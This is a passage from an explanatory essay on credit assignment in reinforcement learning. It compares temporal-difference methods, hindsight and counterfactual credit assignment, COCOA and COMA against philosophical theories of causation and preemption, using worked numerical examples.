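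Suppose the robot's estimates all start at zero, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the robot takes the key and wins through door A in each of its first two episodes. In the first episode, the step from the start to the doors brings no reward and leads to a state with an estimate of zero, so the estimate for the start stays at zero. The prize then raises the estimate for being at the doors with the key to 0.5. In the second episode, the step from the start leads to a state with an estimate of 0.5, so the estimate for the start rises to 0.25. Credit moves back one step per episode, so if a task has 100 steps and one reward at the end, the first decision gets no credit until about the hundredth success. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* lists this delay among the method's main weaknesses.

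Eligibility traces speed this up. Each state has a trace $e(s)$, which rises by 1 when the agent visits the state and then fades by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ per step, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Every error now changes all the estimates, in proportion to their traces:

$$e_t(s) = \gamma\lambda\, e_{t-1}(s) + \mathbb{1}[S_t = s], \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta_t\, e_t(s)$$

With $\lambda = 0.9$, the robot's first win raises the estimate for the doors by 0.5 and the estimate for the start by 0.45.

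A trace depends on how recently the agent visited a state, regardless of what that state contributed. If the robot took the key and then wandered about for 100 steps before trying a door, the trace for the start would have faded to about 0.00003, and the last few steps of wandering would get far more credit than the key. In a small task where the agent sees the full state, the estimates still approach the true values with enough repetition, whatever $\lambda$ is, so relying on recency mainly slows learning. In a long and noisy task, learning may be too slow to be practical. Harutyunyan and colleagues accept time as a reasonable proxy for cause and effect, but they think an agent could learn a better one.

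Methods that adjust the policy directly also assign credit based on timing. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, makes each action more or less likely in proportion to $G_t - V(S_t)$, the return that followed it minus the return the agent expected. (It also works without subtracting the expected return, but with more noise.) For taking the key, the difference is $1 - 0.54 = +0.46$ when the robot wins and −0.54 when it loses. These values average to the advantage, 0.24, but the agent needs many episodes to average out the luck.

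Designers often reduce this noise by discounting. In *Would I have gotten that reward?*, Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) point out that discounting then works as a rule for assigning credit, because a reward reinforces an action $k$ steps earlier in proportion to $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an action 100 steps before the reward gets almost no credit, even if no other action affected the reward.

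### Hindsight credit assignment

Harutyunyan and colleagues replaced time with a comparison of two probabilities. One is the policy's probability of choosing the action. The other is the probability that the agent chose it, given what happened later, which they call the hindsight distribution, $h$. The robot takes the key in half of all episodes but in 39 of every 54 wins, so a win raises the probability that it took the key from 0.5 to 0.72. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the two also measures how much the action changes the chance of the outcome $u$:

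$$\frac{h(a \mid s, u)}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(u \mid s, a)}{P(u \mid s)}$$

For the key and the prize, both sides equal $0.78/0.54 = 1.44$. A ratio of 1 would mean the action was irrelevant to the outcome.

In one version of the method, the outcome is a later state, and the ratio weights the reward the agent gets there:

$$q_\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^k\, \frac{h_k(a \mid s, S_k)}{\pi(a \mid s)}\, R_k\right]$$

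The average includes all episodes from state $s$, even those where the agent took a different action. An episode where the robot left the key behind can therefore change its estimate for taking the key, which doesn't happen in REINFORCE. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) explains that the agent has to estimate the immediate reward $r(s,a)$ separately because a ratio for the current state would describe the chance of returning to that state later.

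The other version uses the whole return as the outcome, and the credit for the action taken is

$$\left(1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s, G)}\right) G.$$

Taking the key gets a credit of $1 - 0.5/0.72 = 0.31$ when the robot wins and zero when it loses, which again averages to 0.24. This version works only if every action could produce every return. If the robot never won without the key, leaving the key behind would get zero credit in every episode, although its advantage would be −0.39.

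The agent learns $h$ by training a classifier to predict the agent's past actions from their outcomes. This is ordinary supervised learning, and there are usually far fewer actions to predict than states.

In 2019, Harutyunyan and colleagues compared both versions with a standard policy-gradient method on three small tasks, averaging 100 runs:

- **Shortcut.** At each state in a chain, the agent could jump to the goal or continue along the chain. Every step cost 1 and the goal paid 1. An agent that usually takes the long way has few chances to learn about the jump, but the state version could learn about it from the other episodes too, and it switched to the shortcut sooner.
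- **Delayed effect.** The first choice decided whether the episode ended well or badly, and the states in between looked identical. The standard method failed when it estimated returns from only three steps of reward. It succeeded with full returns, but did worse as the experimenters added random rewards along the way. The state version coped best with that noise. The return version did about as well as the standard method, because it had to learn the distribution of the noise to interpret a return.
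- **Ambiguous bandit.** Two actions led to rewards averaging 1 and 2, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and sometimes each action led to the other's reward. Both versions beat the standard method. When the experimenters hid which state the agent had reached, only the return version did.

These tasks were tiny, and the method depends on a good estimate of $h$. In *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2021) asked how an agent could learn $h$ efficiently from limited data. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) addressed how to estimate the ratio stably enough for training.

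### Counterfactual credit assignment

Mesnard and colleagues wanted to separate skill from luck. In their football example, Alice learns how strong her teammate Megan is only during the game, but afterwards she can use this to revise the result she should have expected. Given Megan's strength, a win was likely, so it is weak evidence that Alice's moves were good.

Their method summarizes this kind of later information in a variable $\Phi_t$ and gives the action the credit

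$$G_t - V(S_t, \Phi_t), \qquad \text{where } \Phi_t \text{ is independent of } A_t \text{ given } S_t.$$

Mesnard and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the expected direction of the policy update does not change, and the average squared credit is no larger than with $V(S_t)$.

In the earlier example, the robot's chances of winning are 98% with the key and 50% without it on easy days, and 58% and 10% on hard days. This time the robot flips a coin to decide whether to take the key, and finds out only afterwards what kind of day it was. Its expected return was 0.74 if the day was easy and 0.34 if it was hard. Subtracting this from the return gives a win with the key a credit of 0.26 on an easy day and 0.66 on a hard one, instead of 0.46 on both. The average credit for taking the key is still 0.24, but the average squared credit over all episodes falls from 0.248 to 0.208.

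The independence condition stops the agent from overlooking its own influence on the return. If $\Phi$ included whether the robot had the key at the doors, the expected return would be 0.78 whenever it had taken the key. Taking the key would then get an average credit of zero, and the robot would never learn to do it. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness.

In practice, the agent needs no model of the environment. One neural network computes $\Phi$ from the whole episode, and another predicts the return from $\Phi$. A third predicts the agent's action from $\Phi$, and training penalizes the first network if these predictions are any better than the policy's own probabilities.

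The main experiment, in 2021, used a task called Key-to-Door. The agent can pick up a key in one room, which brings no reward, then collect ten apples in a second room, and finally open a door for a reward of 1 if it has the key. In the high-variance version, all the apples in an episode are worth either 1 or 10 each. An agent that collects every apple gets 10 or 100 from them and expects 55, so the reward for the door is easy to miss:

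| Episode | Return minus expected return | Credit once the apples' value is known |
|---|---|---|
| Key and door, valuable apples | +46 | 1 |
| No key, valuable apples | +45 | 0 |
| Key and door, cheap apples | −44 | 1 |
| No key, cheap apples | −45 | 0 |

The new method learned to open the door quickly and consistently over ten runs. A standard actor-critic method, which subtracts only the return expected beforehand, needed about 3 billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening it. When all the apples were worth 1, both methods solved the task, but the two hindsight methods of Harutyunyan and colleagues did poorly.

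In another test, the agent faced up to six tasks mixed together in one episode, with rewards from 2 to 100. The new method solved all of them within 500 million steps. The standard method reliably solved only the tasks with large rewards, even after 2 billion steps.

The new method showed a weakness in a simpler test. The agent had to match a number between −10 and 10, and received a noisy reward along with feedback that combined the number, the agent's action and the noise. The method did well when noise was high but lost some performance when there was almost none. Some information about the action had leaked into $\Phi$, so the agent attributed effects of its own action to luck. Performance fell dramatically when the experimenters weakened the penalty for leaks.

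### COCOA

Meulemans and colleagues went back to the hindsight ratio and changed the outcome. Their method, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis or COCOA, estimates how an action affects the chance of getting a particular reward, by whatever route. The contribution of action $a$ to a rewarding outcome $u$ is

$$w(s,a,u) = \frac{\sum_{k\ge1} P(U_{t+k}=u \mid s,a)}{\sum_{k\ge1} P(U_{t+k}=u \mid s)} - 1 = \frac{h(a \mid s,u)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1.$$

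If $u$ is the prize, the coefficient for taking the key is $0.78/0.54 - 1 = 0.44$, so the robot is 44% more likely to win if it takes the key than if it follows its usual policy. The coefficient for leaving the key is −0.44. The algorithm multiplies each later reward by these coefficients and adjusts the probability of every action in the state, including those the agent didn't take.

The choice of outcome matters because a state often reveals too much about the past. If we see the robot at the doors with the key, we know it took the key. The state version of hindsight credit assignment therefore gives taking the key a coefficient of $1/0.5 - 1 = 1$ for any reward the robot collects in that state, and −1 for any reward it collects without the key. Meulemans and colleagues call such contributions spurious, because the robot could have reached the same reward from a different state. They prove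 that a slightly simplified state version is no better than REINFORCE in the extreme case where every sequence of actions leads to its own state.

The table shows the credit each method gives to taking the key. A dash means the method doesn't update an action the robot didn't take.

| Method | Took key, won (39%) | Took key, lost (11%) | Left key, won (15%) | Left key, lost (35%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
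| Return minus expected return | +0.46 | −0.54 | – | – |
| Hindsight, return version | +0.31 | 0 | – | – |
| Hindsight, state version | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| COCOA | +0.44 | 0 | +0.44 | 0 |

In every row, the credit averages 0.24 over the episodes where the method gives credit or a zero. But its variance is 0.48 for the state version and 0.05 for COCOA, so COCOA should need far fewer episodes to estimate the average. Meulemans and colleagues prove that using the reward itself as the outcome gives the lowest variance of any choice in this family for tasks like this one, where a single decision matters and a reward comes only at the end.

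Their main experiment in 2023 reduced Key-to-Door to a straight track, with the key at the beginning, apples of varying value along the way and a treasure behind the door. With 100 steps between key and door, they first gave each method exact values for the quantities it would normally have to learn. COCOA learned to collect the treasure almost immediately, while both hindsight versions did barely better than REINFORCE. The state version credited picking up the key for the ap 
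ples too, because every state on the track included whether the agent was carrying the key. When the methods had to learn these values with neural networks, COCOA still needed the fewest episodes across 30 runs. As the track was lengthened, COCOA's performance stayed fairly stable while the other methods got worse.

The version of COCOA that identifies outcomes by their reward can also confuse different outcomes with equal rewards. It did noticeably worse when the experimenters made the treasure worth the same as one kind of apple. A second version, which learned to recognize the objects that gave the rewards, still worked well.

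### Are these counterfactuals?

Li, Lee and Bareinboim, who tested their own method against all three of these, say that none is grounded in the counterfactuals of a structural causal model. Researchers in this field use the word "counterfactual" loosely. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, for example, describes a "counterfactual advantage" that compares the return from setting an action with the current value. Mesnard and colleagues would call that return interventional, because it concerns what would happen if the agent acted in some way, whereas a counterfactual concerns what would have happened in an episode that has already taken place.

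The charge is right about hindsight credit assignment. Harutyunyan and colleagues mostly use "counterfactual" for learning about actions the agent didn't take. But they also say that the factor $1 - \pi/h$ expresses an action's impact if everything else, including the environment's randomness, stays the same. This can't be true in general. When the robot leaves the key and wins, the factor is $1 - 0.5/0.28 = -0.8$. The robot already has the largest possible reward, so no other action could have done better with the same luck, and the action's true impact can't be negative.

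The charge is also true of COCOA. Meulemans and colleagues introduce it by asking the counterfactual question of whether the agent would still have reached the reward if it had acted differently. But the coefficient of 0.44 is the same for every prize, including those the robot won without the key, so it measures what taking the key tends to do. They acknowledge this, writing that their coefficients correspond to interventions and that counterfactual reasoning "goes a step further" by holding outside influences fixed.

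For Mesnard and colleagues' method, the charge is too strong, because they prove a link to structural causal models. They write the return as a function $g(s, a, \varepsilon)$ of the state, the action and exogenous noise $\varepsilon$, which covers all later chance events, including the agent's own later choices. They also assume that the model is faithful, meaning that whenever two variables are independent in the data, this is because of how the causes are connected and not because their effects happen to cancel out. Since $\Phi$ is independent of the action, it follows that the action doesn't influence $\Phi$, which must then depend only on the state and the noise. Once we know $\Phi$, learning which action the agent took tells us nothing more about the noise, so

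$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid s, a, \Phi = \varphi] = \int g(s, a, \varepsilon)\, p(\varepsilon \mid s, \varphi)\, d\varepsilon.$$

The left side is an average that the agent can learn from experience. The right side is a counterfactual computed in Pearl's three steps: infer the noise from $\varphi$, set the action to $a$, and recompute the return.

This is a real counterfactual, but it is limited because it uses only the evidence in $\Phi$, and the actual result usually contains more evidence. If $\Phi$ records the kind of day, the method estimates how the robot would have done without the key on a day of that kind, which an experiment could measure. It does not estimate how the robot would have done without the key in this particular episode.

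The faithfulness assumption can also fail. On the machine with the hidden lamp, the robot wins half the time whether or not it presses the button, so the result is independent of its action even though its action decides the result. The result therefore qualifies as $\Phi$, and training would favour it because it predicts the return perfectly. The method would then imply that the robot would have won whatever it did. This is false here, although it is true of the coin machine, which produces the same records.

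Pignatelli and colleagues list such counterfactuals among the newer ways of expressing credit through values, but they think it is still unclear what distinguishes credit from a general measure of an action's influence.

Mesnard and colleagues argue that wrong counterfactuals do no harm in training, because training needs only averages. In their example, two thirds of patients recover with a drug and one third recover without it. In one model, a third of patients always recover, a third recover only with the drug, and the rest never recover. In the other, two thirds recover only with the drug and the rest recover only without it. The average effect is one third in both models, but the average squared credit is 1/6 in the first and 1 in the second. Mesnard and colleagues would train with the first model because its estimates are less noisy, even if the second were true.

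## What should the agent be imagined doing instead, and afterwards?

In a drug trial with a control group, researchers settle the comparison in advance by giving the drug to some patients and not to others. An agent with many possible actions has no such obvious comparison. "If the robot had not taken the key" rules out one action without specifying another. Whatever action we choose instead also changes the situation in which the robot makes its later decisions, so we have to specify those too.

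### Five alternatives to one action

Suppose the robot has more options at the start. It can take the ordinary key with its right hand or its left, take a better key, or leave both keys. Its chance of getting the prize is 0.78 with the ordinary key in either hand, 0.9 with the better key, and 0.3 with neither. Its policy is to take the ordinary key with its right hand 40% of the time and with its left 10%, and to leave both keys the other 50%. In this episode it takes the ordinary key with its right hand.

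| What the robot does instead | Chance of the prize | Credit for the actual action |
|---|---|---|
| A random action, all four equally likely | 0.69 | +0.09 |
| Its policy's usual mix | 0.54 | +0.24 |
| Nothing (it leaves both keys) | 0.30 | +0.48 |
| The best other action (the better key) | 0.90 | −0.12 |
| The most similar action (the left hand) | 0.78 | 0 |

We can use these credits to answer different questions about the same action. Comparing the action with a random one, as McNamee and Chockler do, shows whether the robot needed to decide at all. Comparing it with the policy's usual mix of actions gives the advantage, which shows whether to make the action more likely. Comparing it with the best action, as Murphy's regret does, shows whether the robot made a mistake.

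Each alternative has a weakness. Credit measured against a random action depends on how the designer lists the options. If the robot had ten ways of gripping the ordinary key instead of two, a random action would usually take that key and the credit would fall to 0.03. Doing nothing isn't always neutral, since a driver who keeps the wheel still on a bend will leave the road. The most similar action often has the same effects as the actual one, which was a problem for Lewis too.

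### Removing the event cleanly

In Lewis's 1973 theory, we look at the closest worlds where the cause is absent. Lewis noticed in *Causation As Influence*, a set of lectures from 1999, that this can give the wrong alternative. The closest way for an event not to happen is for something almost identical to happen in its place. If the robot had not taken the key at exactly that moment with exactly that grip, it would have taken it a fraction of a second later and still won, so by this test taking the key made no difference.

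Lewis thought that we instead imagine the event "completely and cleanly excised from history", with no fragment or approximation left behind. That rules out using the left hand as the alternative to using the right. But a Markov decision process gives the next state only for a particular action, so we still have to specify what the agent does instead. If "do nothing" isn't among the actions, we have to choose another one to stand in for it.

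Lewis's other remedy was to consider a range of alterations to the cause. He compared this to finding out how a machine works by wiggling one part at a time and seeing what else moves. We would vary when the robot takes the key, which key it takes and whether it takes one at all, and see whether, when and how the prize arrives. This avoids relying on a single alternative, but Lewis limited the range to alterations that are "not-too-distant". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we then need a measure of how distant an alteration is.

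### This rather than that

Some philosophers conclude that a causal claim is incomplete until we name the alternative. The encyclopedia illustrates this with Suzy, who steals a coconut cake, eats it and becomes ill because she is allergic to coconut. She would have been well if she had left the shop with nothing or stolen a Bath bun, but she would still have been ill if she had paid for the coconut cake. So whether the theft caused her illness seems to depend on what we compare it with.

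Clean excision removes the theft and leaves nothing in its place. Suzy then goes home without a cake and stays well, so the theft counts as a cause of her illness. This misses the sense in which stealing the cake, rather than buying it, made no difference to her illness.

Cei Maslen, Jonathan Schaffer and Robert Northcott have defended contrastive accounts of causation, which build the comparison into the causal relation. Schaffer summarizes his 2005 version as "c rather than C* causes e rather than E*". For example, stealing the cake rather than leaving with nothing caused Suzy to be ill rather than well, but stealing it rather than buying it did not.

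Followers of Lewis can reply that the theft was a cause whatever the context, and that context affects only whether it is worth mentioning. A doctor doesn't need to know how Suzy got the cake, but the theft is relevant if we are discussing whether her shoplifting has had bad consequences for her. Schaffer, in *Causal Contextualism*, answers that he knows of nobody who has worked out this kind of explanation in detail.

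We can assign credit without settling that dispute, because the calculation needs a definite alternative either way. Schaffer's example of a railway switch shows how to specify one. The switch has three settings: "broken" leads to disaster, "local" takes the train slowly to the station, and "express" takes it there quickly. Someone sets it to local. Setting it to local rather than broken caused the passengers to arrive, but setting it to local rather than express only caused them to arrive slowly rather than quickly.

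In reinforcement learning, the reward determines which differences in the outcome count. If the reward is 1 for any safe arrival, choosing local gets a credit of 1 compared with broken and 0 compared with express. If the reward for a fast arrival is 2, the credit compared with express becomes −1. By setting the reward, the designer chooses the contrast for the effect, but not for the action. Schaffer concedes that there is no obvious general procedure for recovering the action's contrast from a causal claim.

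### Two baselines for a team

Engineers have faced this choice when training teams of agents that share one reward. Suppose two robots deliver boxes. A heavy box earns the team 3, a light box earns 1, and waiting earns nothing. Robot 1 delivers a light box and Robot 2 a heavy one, so the team gets 4. If each robot learns from that total, Robot 1's credit depends partly on what Robot 2 did.

Difference rewards deal with this by replacing one agent's action and keeping the others' actions the same:

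$$D^i = r(s, \mathbf{a}) - r(s, (\mathbf{a}^{-i}, c^i))$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the list of everyone's actions, $\mathbf{a}^{-i}$ is the list without agent $i$'s, and $c^i$ is a default action for agent $i$. If the default is to wait, Robot 1 gets $4 - 3 = 1$ and Robot 2 gets $4 - 1 = 3$. Any change in an agent's action that raises its difference reward also raises the team's reward, because the subtracted term doesn't depend on that agent's action.

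*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the comparison slightly differently, as one with the reward the team would have received without that agent. This can change the answer, because a robot waiting in a doorway may block its partner, but an absent robot can't.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, had two complaints about difference rewards. They usually require an extra simulation for each agent, and a user has to pick the default action, which can be difficult. Their method, COMA, instead trains a network called a critic to estimate the action-value $Q$ of everyone's actions together. It then compares an agent's action with the average over that agent's own policy:

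$$A^i(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{b} \pi^i(b \mid \tau^i)\, Q(s, (\mathbf{a}^{-i}, b))$$

Here $\tau^i$ is what agent $i$ has seen and done so far. A single pass of the critic estimates the value of every action agent $i$ could take, so COMA doesn't need the extra simulations.

Suppose Robot 1 delivers a heavy box 80% of the time, delivers a light one 10% of the time, and waits the other 10%. If Robot 2 delivers a heavy box, the team can expect $0.8 \times 6 + 0.1 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 3 = 5.5$.

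| Robot 1's action | Team reward | Difference reward | COMA credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy box | 6 | 3 | +0.5 |
| Light box | 4 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Wait | 3 | 0 | −2.5 |

Delivering the light box counts as a contribution under the difference reward, because the robot did better than it would have by waiting, and as a mistake under COMA, because it did worse than it usually does. Both judgments are reasonable. But the two scores differ by the same 2.5 for every action, so the gaps between actions are identical. In a one-step task like this, both scores therefore change the policy in the same direction on average. The choice of baseline affects how noisy the learning is, but it matters much more for explaining what Robot 1 contributed.

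Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on combat in the video game StarCraft, where each unit saw only part of the battlefield. COMA did significantly better on average than other methods of the same type, and its best agents were competitive with controllers that could see the whole battlefield.

COMA's average is straightforward to compute when each agent has a short list of actions, but less so when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For such cases, Foerster and colleagues suggested averaging over a random sample of actions. Huang (2026), in *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control*, objects that the critic may have had little training on the sampled actions and so estimate their values inaccurately. Huang's method instead draws a default from the agent's past actions. In simulated motorway driving with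 two to seven controlled cars, it consistently outperformed COMA and several other methods, and a single past action worked better as a baseline than an average of several.

Huang also argues, less convincingly, that random sampling biases the direction of learning. The proof that the new baseline adds no bias relies on the baseline not depending on the agent's current action. A baseline that uses an independently sampled action would meet that condition too, so the improvement probably comes from more reliable estimates.

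### What the agent does next

COMA keeps the other agents' actions fixed for only one step. Its action-value is the expected return if all the agents follow their policies after that, responding to whatever situation they are in. We could instead replay the later actions that the agents actually took.

Suppose door A stays locked without the key. If the robot had left the key, it could react by trying door B, as its policy says, or it could replay its actual choice of door:

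| Door it actually tried | Chance of the prize with the key | Without the key, reacting | Without the key, replaying | Key's effect, reacting | Key's effect, replaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door A (80%) | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Door B (20%) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.72 |

Replaying exaggerates the key's effect because we imagine the robot pushing at a locked door that it would never have tried. Replaying also misses the effect of actions whose purpose is to gather information. Suppose the prize is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a sign shows which. The robot reads the sign, goes right and wins. If it had not read the sign, it would have had to guess, so reading it raised the chance of winning from 0.5 to 1. But if we replay the actual move to the right, the robot wins without reading anything, and reading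 gets no credit.

McNamee and Chockler let the agent react. Lewis does too, because the robot's program keeps running as usual after the small miracle. Replaying the later actions makes more sense if they were fixed in advance, as when a machine follows a script without sensing its surroundings.

If the agent reacts, the credit for an early action depends on its later behaviour, as we saw with the key's advantage. Let $x$ be the probability that the robot tries door A when it has the key. The key's effect is then

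$$[0.9x + 0.3(1 - x)] - 0.3 = 0.6x.$$

This is 0.48 for the original robot, where $x$ is 0.8, but 0 if the robot always tries door B and 0.6 if it always tries door A.

This dependence can hold back learning. A robot that always tries door B has no reason to take the key, and if it never takes the key, it can't find out that door A is better with it. To learn this, it has to happen to take the key and then try door A. The dependence also means that credit calculated early in training can become outdated even if the early action and the environment haven't changed.

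### Which whole run is closest?

So far we have chosen the alternative action and the later behaviour separately. In *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions*, Parreaux, Piribauer and Baier (2023) choose both together by treating each possible run of a system as one of Lewis's possible worlds. A distance function $d$ measures how different two runs are.

Suppose the actual run $\pi$ passes through a set of states $C$ and reaches an effect $E$. Then $C$ is a cause of $E$ on that run if

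1. at least one complete run avoids $C$, and
2. every run that avoids $C$ and is as close as possible to $\pi$ also avoids $E$.

In their example, a motorway runs north past a town, with exits A, B and C, and another motorway leads east from the far side. A driver takes exit B, goes straight through the town and gets stuck in traffic at access road B, while the other access roads are clear. If we label each stretch of road by its direction, her route begins north, north, east and continues east.

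The distance between two routes is the number of positions where their labels differ. Taking exit A changes the second label from north to east, and taking exit C changes the third from east to north. Each route differs from the actual trip in only one label, so these are the closest routes that avoid exit B. Both go straight through the town and miss the traffic, so taking exit B was a cause of getting stuck. Exit B wasn't strictly necessary for getting stuck, because other routes through the town lead to access road B without it, but those routes differ more from the actual trip.

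Parreaux and colleagues consider three distances:

- **Prefix distance** is $2^{-n}$, where $n$ is the number of steps for which two runs agree before they first differ.
- **Hamming distance** is the number of positions where the labels differ, as in the motorway example.
- **Levenshtein distance** is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence of labels into the other.

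The choice of distance can change whether something counts as a cause. In another of their examples, the actual run has the labels *abcd*, and two other runs avoid the suspected cause. Both leave the actual run at the same point, so they tie on prefix distance. One of them still reaches the effect, so the suspected cause doesn't count as a cause. But that run has the labels *abad*, while the other has the same labels as the actual run and is therefore closer on Hamming distance. This closer run avoids the effect, so under Hamming distance the suspected cause does count as a cause.

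For the robot, the choice of distance partly decides whether it replays its later actions. Suppose that both doors now have a prize, but door A won't open without the key. The robot took the key and won through door A, and without the key its program would have sent it to door B. (Whether a back-up like this should cancel the key's credit is a separate problem.)

| How we choose the run without the key | Door it tries | Is the key a cause? |
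|---|---|---|
| The robot follows its program | B, and wins | No |
| Prefix distance | A and B tie, and B wins | No |
| Hamming distance, comparing actions | A, and fails | Yes |
| Hamming distance, comparing actions and result | A and B tie, and B wins | No |

Comparing actions by Hamming distance favours runs that repeat the actual actions, while prefix distance treats all continuations after the first difference as equally close. Including the result in the comparison also changes the verdict, because a run that wins through door B then resembles the actual run in one more way. None of these distances excludes runs that the robot's program would never produce, so we would have to exclude those separately to stay within its policy.

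Parreaux and colleagues suggest prefix distance when we know nothing about the system's structure, and Hamming distance when the system moves through numbered stages. They think Levenshtein distance may suit labels that stand for actions. If a robot pauses once and then carries on as before, all its later actions shift by one position. Hamming distance may count a difference at every later step, while Levenshtein distance counts the pause as one insertion.

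For a given finite run, we can check in polynomial time whether a suspected set of states is a cause, whichever of the three distances we use. The computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, even though the number of possible runs can grow exponentially. For Hamming distance, we give each state a weight of 1 if its label differs from the actual one at that step, and 0 otherwise. We then remove the suspected states and find the lowest total weight among runs that reach the effect and among runs that avoid it. The suspected states are a cause if the lowest total is strictly smaller for the runs that avoid the effect.

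Parreaux and colleagues also ask why a strategy loses a game against an opponent. A set of positions is a cause of the loss if the closest strategies that avoid those positions all win. They can check whether a set is a cause in polynomial time for a version of prefix distance, and for a version of Hamming distance if play can never return to an earlier position. Verifying that a proposed repair changes as few decisions as possible is harder. For Hamming distance, this is coNP-complete, so it has no polynomial-time solution unless P = NP.

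### Choosing for a purpose

These results show how hard it is to apply a distance, but Parreaux and colleagues leave the choice of distance to future experiments. Lewis's priorities are a good reason to keep the past fixed, but they don't determine whether we should imagine a robot without the ordinary key taking the better one or leaving both. No general principle seems to pick out one baseline or one distance, so the choice has to depend on why we are asking.

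If we want to simplify a policy, a random action is a sensible alternative because the simplified agent will act at random. But we should then also assume the simplified agent's later behaviour. If it will choose its door at random too, the key's effect is 0.3, not 0.48. For training, we should use the current policy's later behaviour and a baseline that reduces noise. To investigate a failure, we probably want to compare the action with the best one the agent could have identified at the time, followed by competent decisions.

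The question depends on a purpose, but its answer isn't arbitrary. On the contrastive view, once we have named the alternatives, it is a fact whether one thing rather than another caused the result. For the original robot, the complete claim is that taking the key rather than leaving it raises the chance of the prize by 0.48, provided that the robot tries door A 80% of the time when it has the key.

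## What if the reward would have come anyway?

The robot in the earlier example used the key to win through door A, but would have won through door B without it. The prize therefore doesn't depend on taking the key, even though the robot used the key to get it. Philosophers call this preemption, where one cause produces the effect and prevents a back-up from producing it. Preemption is common for agents that can recover from their own mistakes, because they have a back-up for nearly everything they do.

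### Two assassins and two rocks

Lewis's 1973 theory can handle some of these cases. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two assassins, A and B, agree that one of them will shoot a dictator, and both take aim. A fires and kills him. B sees her pull the trigger and doesn't shoot. If A had not taken aim, B would have shot the dictator, so the death doesn't depend on A's taking aim. But a causal chain connects the two. The bullet in mid-flight depends on A's taking aim, and the death depends on the bullet, because by then B has decided not to shoot. No such chain leads from B's taking aim to the death.

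The key example works the same way if the robot tries only one door. Turning the key in door A depends on having taken it, and the prize depends on turning it. But if the robot would go on to door B whenever door A failed to open, the prize doesn't depend on turning the key, because it would have come anyway.

The chain breaks in a similar way when Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but without her throw, Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The flight of Suzy's rock depends on her throw. But the shattering doesn't depend on that flight, or on any other event between her throw and the shattering, because Billy's rock is still on its way. Philosophers call this late preemption, and the assassins' case early preemption.

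Lewis first tried to solve the problem by imagining a world without Billy. There, the shattering would depend on Suzy's throw, and the process from her throw to the shattering would be the same as in the actual case, so he counted her throw as a cause in the actual case too. He gave up the idea because of cases like the one where a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers obey the major because he outranks the sergeant. But the process from the sergeant's shout to the advance may run its full course, just as it would if the major were silent, so the sergeant's order would also count as a cause.

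### An agent that corrects itself

A robot starts on an open grid with a prize ten squares due east and a limit of 20 steps. Its policy is to take a shortest route from wherever it is. It goes east ten times and gets the prize. If it had gone in another direction at any one of those steps, it would have reached the prize at step 12 instead.

The reward therefore depends on none of the ten steps. Without discounting, McNamee and Chockler's score is zero for each of them. With a tighter limit of eleven steps, a single wrong step would lose the reward, so each step scores 0.75 (a random choice goes east a quarter of the time). With a limit of twelve, each step scores zero again, although the robot has done the same thing.

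To see whether a causal chain helps, we can again make one small, local change and let events run on, as Collins, Hall and Paul also recommend in *Counterfactuals and Causation*. The robot's position after step 5 depends on step 5. To check whether the prize depends on that position, we put the robot on a neighbouring square and let it carry on. It still gets the prize, as it does if we change its position at any other point along the way.

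The arrival doesn't complete the chain either. The robot's steps determine that it arrives at step 10, but the prize doesn't depend on that, because arriving at step 12 would also earn it. The prize does depend on arriving within the limit, but no single step determines whether that happens. The chain holds only if we describe the arrival one way in the first link and the other way in the second.

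Assassin B gives up once A fires, so there is a moment when the death depends on A's bullet. The grid robot can correct itself until the prize ends the episode, so its case is closer to late preemption. The robot's back-up is also harder to remove, because it is the same policy that chose the robot's actual steps, whereas we can imagine Suzy's throw without Billy.

### Is a later reward a different reward?

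One possible reply is that without Suzy's throw, the bottle would have shattered a little later, and that this would have been a different event. Lewis thought this kind of reply was sometimes right. If nobody had hanged the outlaw Ned Kelly, he would have died eventually, but his death would have been a different event. The bottle's case is less clear, since it would have shattered at almost the same time and in almost the same way. We normally allow that the same event could have happened slightly later. Lewis thought we can't say this and then count the smallest delay as making a different event, just to get the right answer about Suzy.

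The philosopher L. A. Paul avoided the question by changing the test. She proposed that one event causes another if, without the first, the second would have happened later or not at all. Suzy's throw passes because it made the bottle shatter sooner, and Billy's fails.

Discounting has a similar effect in reinforcement learning. Suppose the grid robot receives a reward of 1 on the step after it reaches the prize. The return from the start then depends on when it arrives:

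| Discount factor | Return if it arrives at step 10 | Return if it arrives at step 12 | Difference | Share of return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.886 | 0.018 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.282 | 0.066 | 19% |

With a discount factor of 0.99, each step east gets a credit of 0.018 compared with a wrong step, or 0.0135 compared with a random one. This credit is only for arriving sooner. Its size also depends on how steeply the designer discounts, and designers often discount just to reduce noise in training.

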